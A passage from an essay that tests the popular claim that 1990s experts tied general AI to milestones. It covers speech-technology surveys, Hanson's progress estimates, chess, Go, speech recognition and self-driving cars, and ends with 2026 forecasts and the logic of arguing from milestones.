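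| Statement, shortened | 1997 median | "Never" in 1997 | 2003 median | 2021 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 0% | 2010 | 2020 |
| Most automated phone menus accept speech, beyond digits | 2002 | 3% | 2008 | 2021 |
| Television captions are automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 8% | 2012 | 2025 |
| Voice recognition is common in the home | 2007 | 4% | 2011 | 2022 |
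| People normally book flights by talking to a machine on the phone | 2007 | 5% | 2010 | 2030 |
| A machine can chat on the phone for over ten minutes without the caller realising | 2050 | 30% | 2050 | 2030 |
| Voice control in cars is as common as power windows | 2007 | 8% | 2012 | 2030 |
| No more need for speech research | Never | 53% | Never | 2100 |
| Hoarseness from talking is a leading cause of time off work, and people buy keyboards instead | Never | 68% | Never | 2070 |
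| Courts and parliaments are transcribed automatically | 2020 | 6% | 2020 | 2030 |
| A court rejects a voice recording because a computer might have made it | 2020 | 8% | 2020 | 2025 |
| Speech recognition is as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 | 9% | 2030 | 2030 |

The 1997 survey's date for television captions may be a misprint, because Moore and Marxer give it both as 2010 and as three years after the survey. Respondents also weren't always serious. One said the need for speech research had ended in 1984, apparently to suggest that there had already been too much of it. Others gave years such as 4001 and 5001, so medians are more useful here than means. In the 1997 survey, the mean date for the telephone conversation was 2128, 78 years after the median.

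Of the items on the list, that conversation is the closest to general AI. It is an easier test than Turing's because the caller has no reason to be suspicious. But ten minutes of unplanned chat can turn to almost any subject, and a program would need a lot of everyday knowledge to follow it.

In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov and the first continuous dictation software came out, the same 81 people predicted that dictation would be on most new PCs in 2000 and that a machine would pass for a person on the phone in 2050. 30% thought a machine would never do so, while none thought dictation would never become standard. Anyone who considered general AI harder than small talk would have had to expect it even later.

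This comparison is a little unfair, because the dictation statement is about whether computers come with dictation, not how well it works. In the 1997 discussion, many attendees were sure that most PCs would have dictation but much less sure how many people would use it. A recogniser as accurate as a human transcriber is a better measure of ability. The median prediction for that was 2020, still 30 years before the date predicted for the conversation.

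The gap between the two medians also doesn't show how much individual answers varied. The earliest answer for the telephone conversation was 1998, so at least one attendee thought it was about to happen. Some respondents probably used 2050, a round number, to mean something like "a long way off", since the combined answers in Moore and Marxer's 2016 paper on the first four rounds have a peak at that year every time. Neither point gives the popular claim much support, and respondents who used 2050 that way were not predicting that the conversation would come ten years after dictation.

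The organisers found the results surprisingly negative, and after a lively discussion about how funding agencies might react, the attendees agreed not to publish them. The 1997 figures did not appear until 2005. This group withheld its pessimism, although other researchers may have kept their hopes private after the AI winter. The attendees were speech specialists, and researchers in other parts of AI may have had different views.

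### Always ten years away

Moore and Marxer report that the predicted dates moved six years later on average between the 1997 and 2003 surveys. The most common dates were between 2005 and 2010 in the first survey and between 2010 and 2015 in the second, so both groups favoured dates about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 anticipated this and answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain so for another 25.

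The size of the shift depends on the measure. The overall median moved by ten years, from 2010 to 2020. For the ten statements whose median was a date, the average shift was four years. Three of those medians, including the one for the telephone conversation, didn't move. The medians for dictation and human-level transcription moved most, by ten years each.

This habit may explain part of the popular memory. Three of the speech researchers' median forecasts in 1997 were exactly ten years away: voice recognition in the home, booking flights by phone and voice control in cars. Somebody who remembers experts of the time promising talking machines within a decade could be remembering a real forecast, and be wrong only about what kind of machine the experts meant.

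Moore added eight statements in 2003, six of them from books by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose dates could then be compared with those of researchers in the field. They disagreed most about machines that would have to handle ordinary language. Kurzweil had expected most text to come from continuous speech recognition by 2009, while the researchers' median was 2100, with 47% saying never. He expected most routine business transactions to be between a person and a simulated personality by 2009, and they said 2043. For telephones that translate between languages, he said the 2000s and they said 2030. They nearly agreed about pocket-sized listening devices for people with impaired hearing, which Kurzweil expected in 2019 and the researchers in 2020.

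The third round, in 2009, was the most pessimistic. "Never" made up 28% of all answers to the original statements, up from 17% in 1997. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future was generally no nearer than it had been. Respondents' optimism did not correlate with how long they had worked in the field.

Some of this pessimism was about whether customers would want a product even if the technology worked. By 2015 the median predicted date for booking flights by voice had slipped to 2032, and 41% of respondents said it would never be normal, because the web had turned out to be more convenient.

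The general trend turned in 2015, when the overall median came back to ten years away after reaching 19 in 2009. Moore and Marxer suspected that the launch of Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had raised people's confidence. The change was greatest for the telephone conversation. In 2009, 36% had called it impossible, and in 2015 only 5% did. Its distance from the two speech milestones had been shrinking all along:

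| Survey | Dictation on most new PCs | Human-level transcription | Unnoticed phone conversation | Years from dictation to conversation | Years from transcription to conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2000 | 2020 | 2050 | 50 | 30 |
| 2003 | 2010 | 2030 | 2050 | 40 | 20 |
| 2009 | 2015 | 2035 | 2050 | 35 | 15 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 2030 | 2035 | 19 | 5 |
| 2021 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 10 | 0 |

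Until 2009 the gap narrowed because the expected dates for the milestones kept slipping while the date for conversation stayed at 2050. After that it narrowed mainly because the expected date for conversation moved earlier. The 2021 respondents were the only ones who expected a machine that could pass for a person on the phone ten years after dictation became standard, which is roughly the gap people now attribute to the 1990s. The 2021 figures come from 21 volunteers at an online workshop, so I wouldn't rely on them too heavily for exact dates, but the direction is clear enough.

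Contrary to the popular story, the 1997 respondents were too optimistic about dictation, a narrow product, and too pessimistic about the conversational machines that came later. They expected dictation on most new PCs within three years, but the 2021 respondents dated it to 2020. They did not expect a machine to pass as human in ordinary conversation until 2050, which looks much too late given how well language models now converse.

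### Lists of inventions

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation invented, is a more formal way to collect experts' predicted dates. The organisers poll a group of experts several times and show them the group's earlier answers between rounds. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) used it in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* to ask AI experts when various hypothetical products would reach the prototype stage and when they would go on sale. The paper describes machines as still far from anything as complex as human thought, so here too forecasts of AI products appeared alongside doubts about general AI.

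The best-known panel forecasts of the 1990s were much less formal. *Reality Check* (1996), by Brad Wieners and David Pescovitz, grew out of a Wired magazine column that predicted dates for developments such as electric cars and contact with extraterrestrial life. According to the synopsis on AbeBooks, Wired consulted more than 100 experts. Bill Bennett's *Checking Wired's reality check* (2010) checks three of the book's forecasts for 2010. Audio CDs had become the second-choice format four or five years early. "Smart drugs" had not arrived, as far as Bennett knew, and neither had a robot surgeon that patients could swallow as a pill.

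The robot surgeon is the closest of the three to AI, and it is a narrow system with one job. Three items are too few to tell us much about the book, let alone the decade. Any such list, including Moore's, also gives each item its own year without recording whether one was expected to lead to another. A long gap between two dates can be evidence against a conditional forecast, as it is for dictation and conversation, but a short gap wouldn't show that anyone thought the first would bring about the second.

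### Hanson's question about the past

Robin Hanson, who commented on Moravec's 1998 paper, was an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI and tried a different kind of question. According to his *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked people with about twenty years in a field what share of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in that time, and whether progress was speeding up. His own answer for probabilistic reasoning was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and the few colleagues he asked there roughly agreed.

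Hanson kept asking people he met at conferences and talks until 2017. Of the 14 he names, eight said 5% or 10% for at least one field. Three said less than 1%, for computer-assisted training, robotic grasping and explanations that people can understand. Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that obeys a set of rules) had passed human level more than twenty years earlier.

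If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in 20 years, the rest will take 20 × (1 − f) / f years at the same speed. An answer of 10% therefore implies another 180 years, 5% implies 380, and Cardie's 20% implies 80. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and perhaps many centuries.

The twenty-year periods began between 1992 and 1997, so they include Deep Blue's victory and the arrival of commercial dictation. Most of the people Hanson asked had worked through those events and still thought their own fields had nearly all of the distance left to go. But the AI effect could have influenced their answers, because a researcher who no longer counts a solved problem as part of the field will underestimate how far the field has come. Hanson saw a related danger, that people would redefine a field around its successes, and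 told respondents to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years before. That helps, but it relies on respondents remembering what they used to think.

It's also unclear what the researchers meant by "human level". Francesca Rossi said constraint reasoning had come 10% of the way. Henry Kautz agreed with Faltings that constraint satisfaction had reached human level twenty years earlier and was now beyond it. They may have had different problems in mind, but the percentages can't be precise measurements if experts on such similar subjects disagree this much.

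AI Impacts notes two advantages of the method: researchers know more about their field's past than about its future, and a question about the past should be less vulnerable to the usual optimism about one's own projects. However, a much larger survey in 2016 included similar questions, and the answers did not seem to imply such long waits, although nobody had analysed them carefully.

The weakest part was the assumption of a constant rate of progress, and the later answers cast doubt on it. Up to the beginning of 2015, only Aaron Dollar, who worked on robotic grasping, had reported any acceleration. Then David Kelley reported it in big data analysis, Kautz in language and Jeff Legault in robotics, each only over the previous two to five years.

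For language, Hanson's extrapolation now looks badly wrong. Cardie's estimate of 20% in 2013 implied human-level ability around 2093, and Kautz's 10% in 2016 implied about 2196, both far too late given what language models can already do. Hanson also asked about AI fields as if each progressed separately, but much of the recent progress has come from one family of models that improved at many of these tasks together.

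## Chess, speech recognition and driving: what was forecast and what followed

Forecasters were often wrong about when machines would reach a milestone. The best-known chess forecast was thirty years too early. One expert thought the board game Go might take a hundred years, but it took nineteen. Machines have played chess at champion level and taken dictation for almost three decades, and driverless cars have carried members of the public for six years. That is long enough to see much of what each achievement led to.

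### Chess

In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI, Herbert Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years, which are reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would also write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". In 1957 only a few programs could play chess at all, and another of the talk's examples of progress was a program that had learned to tell an O from an A.

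Only these four forecasts have a date, while the talk's broader prediction, of machines with the range of the human mind, was for "a visible future". The talk connects chess to general AI through a shared problem-solving method, although Simon didn't say that a chess champion would bring general AI closer. He and Newell thought they were finding out how people solve problems that have no fixed recipe, and that computers could use the same rules of thumb on chess, theorems or engineering design. A champion that played this way would have been evidence of progress towards general AI.

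The computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon in 1998 to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. In the exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons, adding, "Some people never seem to learn." The chess prediction, at least, is hard to call a success, because its deadline was 1967 and the human champion did not lose until 1997.

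John McCarthy was too hopeful as well. At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, he lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would, as Levy and Newborn recall in *The Levy Bet* (1982), and Donald Michie, their host, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He had written in 1973 that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he would have, since Deep Thought finally beat him in 1989.

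By then some people were underestimating computers instead. In January 1988 a journalist asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought, designed by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Ray Kurzweil came closest to predicting when a computer would beat the world champion. He estimated how many moves ahead a program would have to look to play at that level and when computers would be fast enough, and arrived at 1998, which was one year late. He later said that he didn't regard chess as representative of human intelligence in general.

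Kurzweil's method worked because chess programs improved fairly steadily as computers got faster, whereas Simon's forecast had depended on programmers first finding out how people think.

### How Deep Blue played

A chess program looks ahead by listing its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so looking four single moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million positions (35 × 35 × 35 × 35). Looking fourteen ahead means about four billion trillion, more than any computer could examine.

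A chess program can skip most of these positions. Suppose it has already found a safe move and is checking an alternative. If the opponent has a reply that wins the queen, the program can reject the alternative without examining any other replies, because one good reply is enough to refute it. This technique, alpha-beta pruning, never changes which move the program chooses. When the program examines the best moves first, pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root. For fourteen single moves, that leaves about 64 billion, which a machine that checks 200 million positions a second can get through in a little over five minutes.

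The program also needs a way to score the positions where it stops searching. It usually starts by adding up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. It then adjusts the total for things like how active the pieces are and how safe the king is. Deep Blue's designers wrote its scoring formula themselves, with advice from grandmasters. The program works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side will choose its best move, to select a move in the current position.

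Deep Blue did much of its searching on chips that Feng-hsiung Hsu designed solely for chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives the speed of each chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The 1997 machine had 480 of them, nearly twice the number in Dan Clemmensen's comment on Moravec's paper. In theory it could search about a billion positions a second, but it managed about 200 million because it is hard to divide a search in a way that keeps every chip usefully busy. Schaeffer puts the human rate at about two positions a second.

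Earlier programmers had tried something closer to Simon's idea, writing programs that considered only the promising moves, as people do. According to Sweeney's *That's AI?* (2003), these programs became extremely complicated and played mediocre chess, and programmers abandoned them for simpler ones that relied on faster hardware. A computer did become champion, but the method it used removed most of the reason for linking chess with general AI.

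Beating the world chess champion soon stopped requiring a supercomputer. Hsu wrote in 1999 that a chip made with newer technology might beat the champion in a desktop computer or even a laptop. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary PC without a special chip, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. It searched about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed, but programmers had found better ways to choose which lines to search and to score them.

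Very little of this carried over to other tasks. Similar search methods worked for other board games, such as checkers and Othello, where a program knows the rules exactly and can see the whole position. They did not help with conversation, which has no list of legal moves and no score. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chess Match Tests Limits Of Computer 'Intelligence'* (1997), published the day before Kasparov's second match with Deep Blue began, was cautious about whether computers would ever be as intelligent as people, saying that researchers were still "decades away from understanding emotion and consciousness".

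### Go

Eleven weeks after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) presented Go as a much better test than chess. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed the game, said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at it, "maybe even longer". He thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. A foundation in Taiwan had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion. The offer was due to expire in 2000, and programmers hoped it would be extended by another century or two.

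The article also says that a computer victory at Go would mean AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Few 1990s statements about these milestones come closer to the popular claim. But computers still played Go badly, and the only date in the article is a century away, so a reader who believed it in 1997 would have had no reason to expect general AI by 2007.

Deep Blue's method was unsuited to Go for two reasons. First, there were too many positions to search. A Go player has about 200 possible moves on average, so looking fourteen single moves ahead, even with good pruning, leaves about ten thousand trillion positions. The New York Times calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose one move. Second, the machine would have had no good way to score the positions it reached. Go has no king and no pieces of different value, and a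 single stone can turn a large, apparently secure territory into the opponent's. Strong players judge such positions by recognising patterns that programmers struggled to write down. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best programs, concluded that a program would have to "play smart like a person".

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned the patterns instead. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training one neural network on 30 million positions from games between strong players until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. The best result from other groups was 44%. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the researchers adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

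Another network learned to estimate who was winning. The researchers first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions differ by only one stone, and the network memorised the results. Its error on new positions was 0.37, about twice its error on the training positions. They fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, which made the two errors almost equal at about 0.23. During a match, AlphaGo used a separate network to pick the moves worth exploring. It scored the resulting positions by combining the estimate of who was winning with the results of quick simulated games.

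AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Silver and colleagues note that people had thought such a victory was at least ten years away. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Against Fan it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, though it needed 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Within about three years, free programs on home computers could beat top professionals.

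The work on Go was more reusable than the work on chess. Deep Blue's designers wrote its scoring formula specifically for chess, whereas AlphaGo's training methods didn't depend on Go. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used a single learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting only from the rules. It still had to learn each game separately, and all three have exact rules and a clear winner.

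Fotland was partly right, because AlphaGo beat the Go champions with something a little more like human judgement instead of brute force. But that judgement was also narrow, and AlphaGo could not have explained the rules of Go to a beginner.

### Speech recognition

Dragon Systems, founded by the speech researchers Jim and Janet Baker, introduced its continuous dictation program in April 1997, and IBM released its own within months. Some enthusiasts expected people to dictate most of their letters and thought live translation on a PC was only one step further.

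Bill Gates made the best-known forecast, which Schreiber, in *Bill Gates’ predictions about speech recognition*, dates to 1 October 1997. Gates said that within ten years Microsoft would have "perfected speech recognition and speech output well enough" for both to become a standard part of the interface, alongside the keyboard and mouse. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) quotes the same sentence but wrongly presents it as a prediction that speech would overtake the keyboard. Gates apparently went further elsewhere, though. The journalist Jim Forbes (1997), in *Speak Now, or Hold Your PC*, reported him as saying that speech would soon be the main way of controlling a PC.

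The October forecast was fairly accurate about the availability of speech recognition but poor on its quality. Microsoft built speech recognition into Windows Vista, released to the public in January 2007. At a demonstration the previous summer, the software had transcribed the opening of a letter to "Mom" as "Dear aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all". In either version, Gates was predicting a way to operate a computer, and a computer can take dictation accurately without understanding it.

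The recognisers of 1997 worked by combining two kinds of probability. The program cut the sound into slices of about a hundredth of a second and measured how much energy each slice had at different pitches. An acoustic model, built from many hours of recorded speech, estimated how likely each speech sound was to produce those measurements. A pronunciation dictionary linked the sounds to words. A language model then estimated how likely the words were to occur together, usually by counting three-word sequences in a large collection of text. The program looked for the sentence W that gave the highest value of

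P(sound | W) × P(W),

where the first term comes from the acoustic model and the second from the language model.

"Write a letter" and "right a letter" sound the same, so the acoustic model can't distinguish them. If the first phrase is a thousand times more common in the text collection, the language model gives it a higher probability and the program selects it, which requires no understanding of what a letter is.

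Researchers measure speech recognition accuracy by word error rate, the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. A program that gets one word wrong and misses another in a 20-word sentence has an error rate of 10%. The rate depends heavily on the kind of speech. In the mid-1990s, the best research systems had error rates below 10% when people read newspaper articles aloud, but about 40% when strangers chatted on the telephone.

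| Year | Kind of speech or system | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Newspaper text read aloud | Under 10% |
| Mid-1990s | Telephone conversation | About 40% |
| 2011 | Telephone conversation, older acoustic model | 27% |
| 2011 | The same conversations, neural network | 18.5% |
| 2015 | Conversational speech, Google and IBM | 8% |
| 2017 | Google's recogniser | Under 5% |

The figures come from different tests, so the table shows the general trend better than the size of any one step. The two results for 2011 can be compared directly because Microsoft researchers tested both systems on the same telephone calls. Replacing the older acoustic model with a neural network removed about a third of the errors. Other groups soon made the same change, and later systems used neural networks for nearly the whole process.

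The figures for 2015 and 2017 come from a timeline of the field in Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. The timeline shows how quickly opinion changed. In March 2014 Google's co-founder Larry Page admitted that speech recognition was "not very good". In August 2017 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, announced that its recogniser had matched human performance. If that announcement is the right test, the median date of 2020 from Moore's 1997 survey was a good forecast.

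It is harder to say when dictation became routine, because people could have it for years without using it. Moore's timeline includes a 2016 Stanford study that found speech recognition had become faster than typing, and a survey from the same year in which only 3% of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in public. Techdirt had already pointed out that an office full of people talking to their computers would be unbearable. The mid-2010s are a reasonable date for dictation that worked well for most people, nearly twenty years after it first went on sale.

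Machines turned out to be able to recognise words without understanding them. In January 2016, Huang predicted that machines would match people at recognition within three years, but added that "understanding is a different story". But one component of speech recognition systems, the language model, did become important outside dictation.

### Driving

Public forecasts about driving in the 1990s were often about roads as much as cars. In 1991 the US Congress set a goal of having an automated road or test track in operation by 1997. The military research agency DARPA had abandoned its autonomous vehicle a few years earlier. The boldest forecasts of fully driverless cars came about twenty years later, and Brooks lists several in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. Elon Musk said in 2015 that Tesla's cars would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, once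 hoped his son would never need a driving licence because driverless cars would be so common by 2020.

Impressive early demonstrations made such forecasts understandable. Brooks was at the 1987 conference where Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer in Munich, announced that a vehicle had driven itself along an autobahn at 90 kilometres an hour. In 1995 two teams made much longer journeys.

Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon travelled about 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called Navlab 5. A computer steered for 98% of the way, while the two men worked the accelerator and brake. The steering program tested several possible curves against the camera's view of the road ahead. It shifted the image to cancel each curve, then chose the curve that left the lane markings and other features along the road straightest. This method needed very little computing power and could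 use almost any marks that ran along the road, including oil stains. The program did not respond to traffic lights, pedestrians or a car stopped in the lane.

Dickmanns's team drove a Mercedes more than 1,600 kilometres between Munich and Denmark, about 95% of it automatically. Their car controlled its own speed as well as its steering, tracked other vehicles and changed lanes to overtake them, at up to 175 kilometres an hour. A safety driver had to step in about every nine kilometres on average, which is roughly every five minutes at motorway speed.

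Both percentages make the systems seem closer to success than they were. A car that handles 98% of a journey still needs a person throughout, because nobody knows when the other 2% will come. Brooks makes this point about modern cars, whose average performance is a poor guide to how they handle the rare situations that delay driverless service.

Engineers tried to avoid some of those situations by changing the road. For the automated highway demonstration in August 1997, they buried magnets along 7.6 miles of freeway near San Diego. Cars followed the magnets, and eight of them drove in a line a few metres apart, exchanging radio messages to keep their distance. The demonstration worked, but the federal government soon withdrew its support. Magnets would have been expensive to install on every road and would not have helped a car respond to a child running into the street.

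Progress resumed when DARPA offered prizes. In its first race, held in the Mojave Desert in 2004, the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's entry won in just under seven hours. The 2007 race took place on the streets of a disused air base, where vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six finished, and a Carnegie Mellon team won. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and recruited heavily from these teams.

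The cars that came out of this work combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and compare the results with a detailed map made in advance. Neural networks identify nearby objects and predict how they will move, and a planning system chooses a path. If the car can't determine what to do, it can stop and send a request for guidance to a person at a remote centre.

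In 2019 Brooks set three conditions for a real autonomous taxi: no human safety driver, passengers from the public who choose the destination and pay, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers. He wrote that no service met even the first. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a service that met all three in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. But Brooks correctly predicted that Tesla would have no such taxis by the end of 2020, by which time Musk was promising a million cars with the necessary hardware.

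Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. By that measure they drive better than people on the streets where they operate. But on 11 November California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. Carscoops reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that one of the two faults behind the recalls had no fix yet.

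The 1995 cars did nearly all their automatic driving on freeways. A modern robotaxi could easily stay in lane from Pittsburgh to San Diego, but it also has to deal with whatever happens on the way, with nobody behind the wheel to help.

Research on self-driving cars has so far used more from the rest of AI than it has contributed. The neural networks that recognise pedestrians came from general research on images, and a robotaxi's maps and planning rules are of little use outside driving.

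Brooks instead argues that a machine with human-level abilities should be able to drive, so general AI can't arrive before machines can drive as people do. In 2019 Urmson expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, and if he was right, general AI was at least that far off. On this view, the ability to drive is necessary for general AI but not sufficient, and Brooks says explicitly that a self-driving car doesn't need general intelligence.

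The argument is valid if general AI must be able to do everything a person can, but not if it only has to do most intellectual tasks, because driving could be one of the exceptions. Current language models can prove theorems and write software even though California has closed its freeways to Waymo. Urmson's 30 to 50 years is also a poor minimum. A reader of Brooks's post pointed to interviews in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years and thought the longer period was needed to spread them everywhere.

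### Ten years after each milestone

The conditional forecast in the popular claim needs a starting date, and each task has at least two in the histories, the first convincing public demonstration and the point when the technology became an ordinary product. The dates for "routine" in this table are approximate, and driving is routine only in certain cities.

| Milestone | First shown | Ten years later | Routine | Ten years later |
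|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion chess | 1997 | 2007 | 2006, on a PC | 2016 |
| Continuous dictation | 1997 | 2007 | About 2016 | About 2026 |
| Long-distance driving | 1995, with a human in the car | 2005 | 2020, first public driverless service | 2030 |
| Champion Go | 2016 | 2026 | About 2019 | About 2029 |

If we count from the events of the 1990s, the forecast was wrong in all three cases. In 2007 the best chess programs could beat any person but could do nothing else. Dictation software still made absurd mistakes, and no car could take a passenger across a city by itself.

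The forecast looks better if the ten years are counted from a later event. Ten years from the first driverless taxi service is 2030, so that version of the forecast is still open. Ten years from AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was March 2026. By then a single AI model could do a very wide range of intellectual work, though whether such models already count as general AI depends on the test. A forecaster who never said which event the ten years started from could claim almost any of these results, which is a good reason to give no credit for a conditional forecast without a clear starting point.

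Even if a forecast gave the correct interval between a milestone and general AI, that could be a coincidence. Showing that the milestone led to general AI would require finding something from it in later systems. Large language models, the most general systems so far, came from neither Deep Blue's search nor the driving systems of the 1990s. Carnegie Mellon did use a small neural network to steer a van around 1990, but language models weren't developed from it.

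Among these technologies, the closest ancestor of today's large language models is the language model in a speech recogniser. It estimated which word was likely to come next, and companies still train large language models on that basic task. The old version counted short sequences of words. Researchers later replaced the counts with neural networks, which can take much more of the preceding text into account. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, a network design first used for translation, and companies then trained very large transformers on huge amounts of text. To predict the next word in a legal argument or a physics solution, a network has to learn something about law or physics, so training on one simple task produced a wide range of abilities. Developers also train current models by rewarding successful answers, much as DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo for winning.

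Dictation was therefore connected to the general systems of the 2020s, but only through one component, the part that tells "write" from "right". Researchers had been using that component since the 1970s, and the success of a dictation product was not what led to the later systems. Someone who tried Dragon's software in 1997 and predicted general AI would have had to guess that this component was the important one.

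### Forecasts of general AI in 2026

Forecasters still disagree by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, said 2047. This milestone is considerably harder than general AI as defined here, because a machine could do most intellectual tasks and still fall short of very good professionals in a few occupations.

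For comparison, Brooks mentions a 2018 book by Martin Ford in which 18 AI specialists' forecasts for general AI averaged about 2099. Brooks's own answer of 2200 raised the average, and he said he wished he had answered 2300. The 2026 panel answered a different and apparently more demanding question, but gave a date about half a century earlier.

The institute polled its panel in April and May, before much of the year's progress in mathematics. That progress was a major reason for the change of mind that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

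Patel is arguing from a milestone, as people in the 1990s are now said to have done. His argument has a better basis than one from Deep Blue would have had, because some of the models that have proved new theorems also write software and answer ordinary questions, whereas Deep Blue's chips could only play chess. He also expects the progress to spread because AI could soon do much of the work of improving AI. The researcher Ege Erdil was less convinced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks later. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

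## What a milestone shows about general intelligence

The simplest argument from a milestone to general AI has four steps, where X is a task such as beating the world chess champion:

1. People need general intelligence to do X.
2. A machine would therefore need it too.
3. A machine has done X.
4. So that machine is generally intelligent, or some machine soon will be.

Anyone can check the third step, so people who disagree about a milestone usually disagree about the first two. Someone who says general AI will come "soon" after a machine does X also assumes that a machine can do X without being general and still be part of the way there. If only a generally intelligent machine could do X, the machine that did it would already be general.

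### Who accepted the premises

Some of the first AI researchers accepted both premises for chess. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck explained in hindsight why chess was not the core of human thought. Many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and people who are brilliant in other ways often play mediocre chess. These observations are evidence against the first premise, and people could make them without a computer.

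Allen Newell made a more careful case in 1973, when he listed what psychologists had found people doing when they play chess, including reasoning, searching, planning, using perception and memory, and learning in several ways, such as from books. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that researchers assumed a champion program would need these abilities too, but that chess requires none of them. Saying "none" is slightly too strong, because Deep Blue did search and evaluate positions, though it managed without most of the abilities Newell listed.

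The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated the second premise most plainly. In a 1979 passage from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, reproduced in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. The programs that could do it would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. On this view, beating everyone at chess would be sufficient to show that a program had general intelligence.

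Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recalls finding the passage far-fetched even in 1979. He wrote his review after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in February 1996. Davis points out that Deep Blue could only produce extremely good moves. It could not explain what checkmate is or answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Hofstadter had changed his mind by then. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told a New York Times reporter after the same match, in an article that survives in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Deep Blue had won only the opening game, so Hofstadter gave up the second premise fifteen months before a computer beat the champion in a match. He thought no less of Kasparov, but he said a chess player can bypass deep thinking, just as one can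 fly without flapping wings. He had ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and now he ranked it below them.

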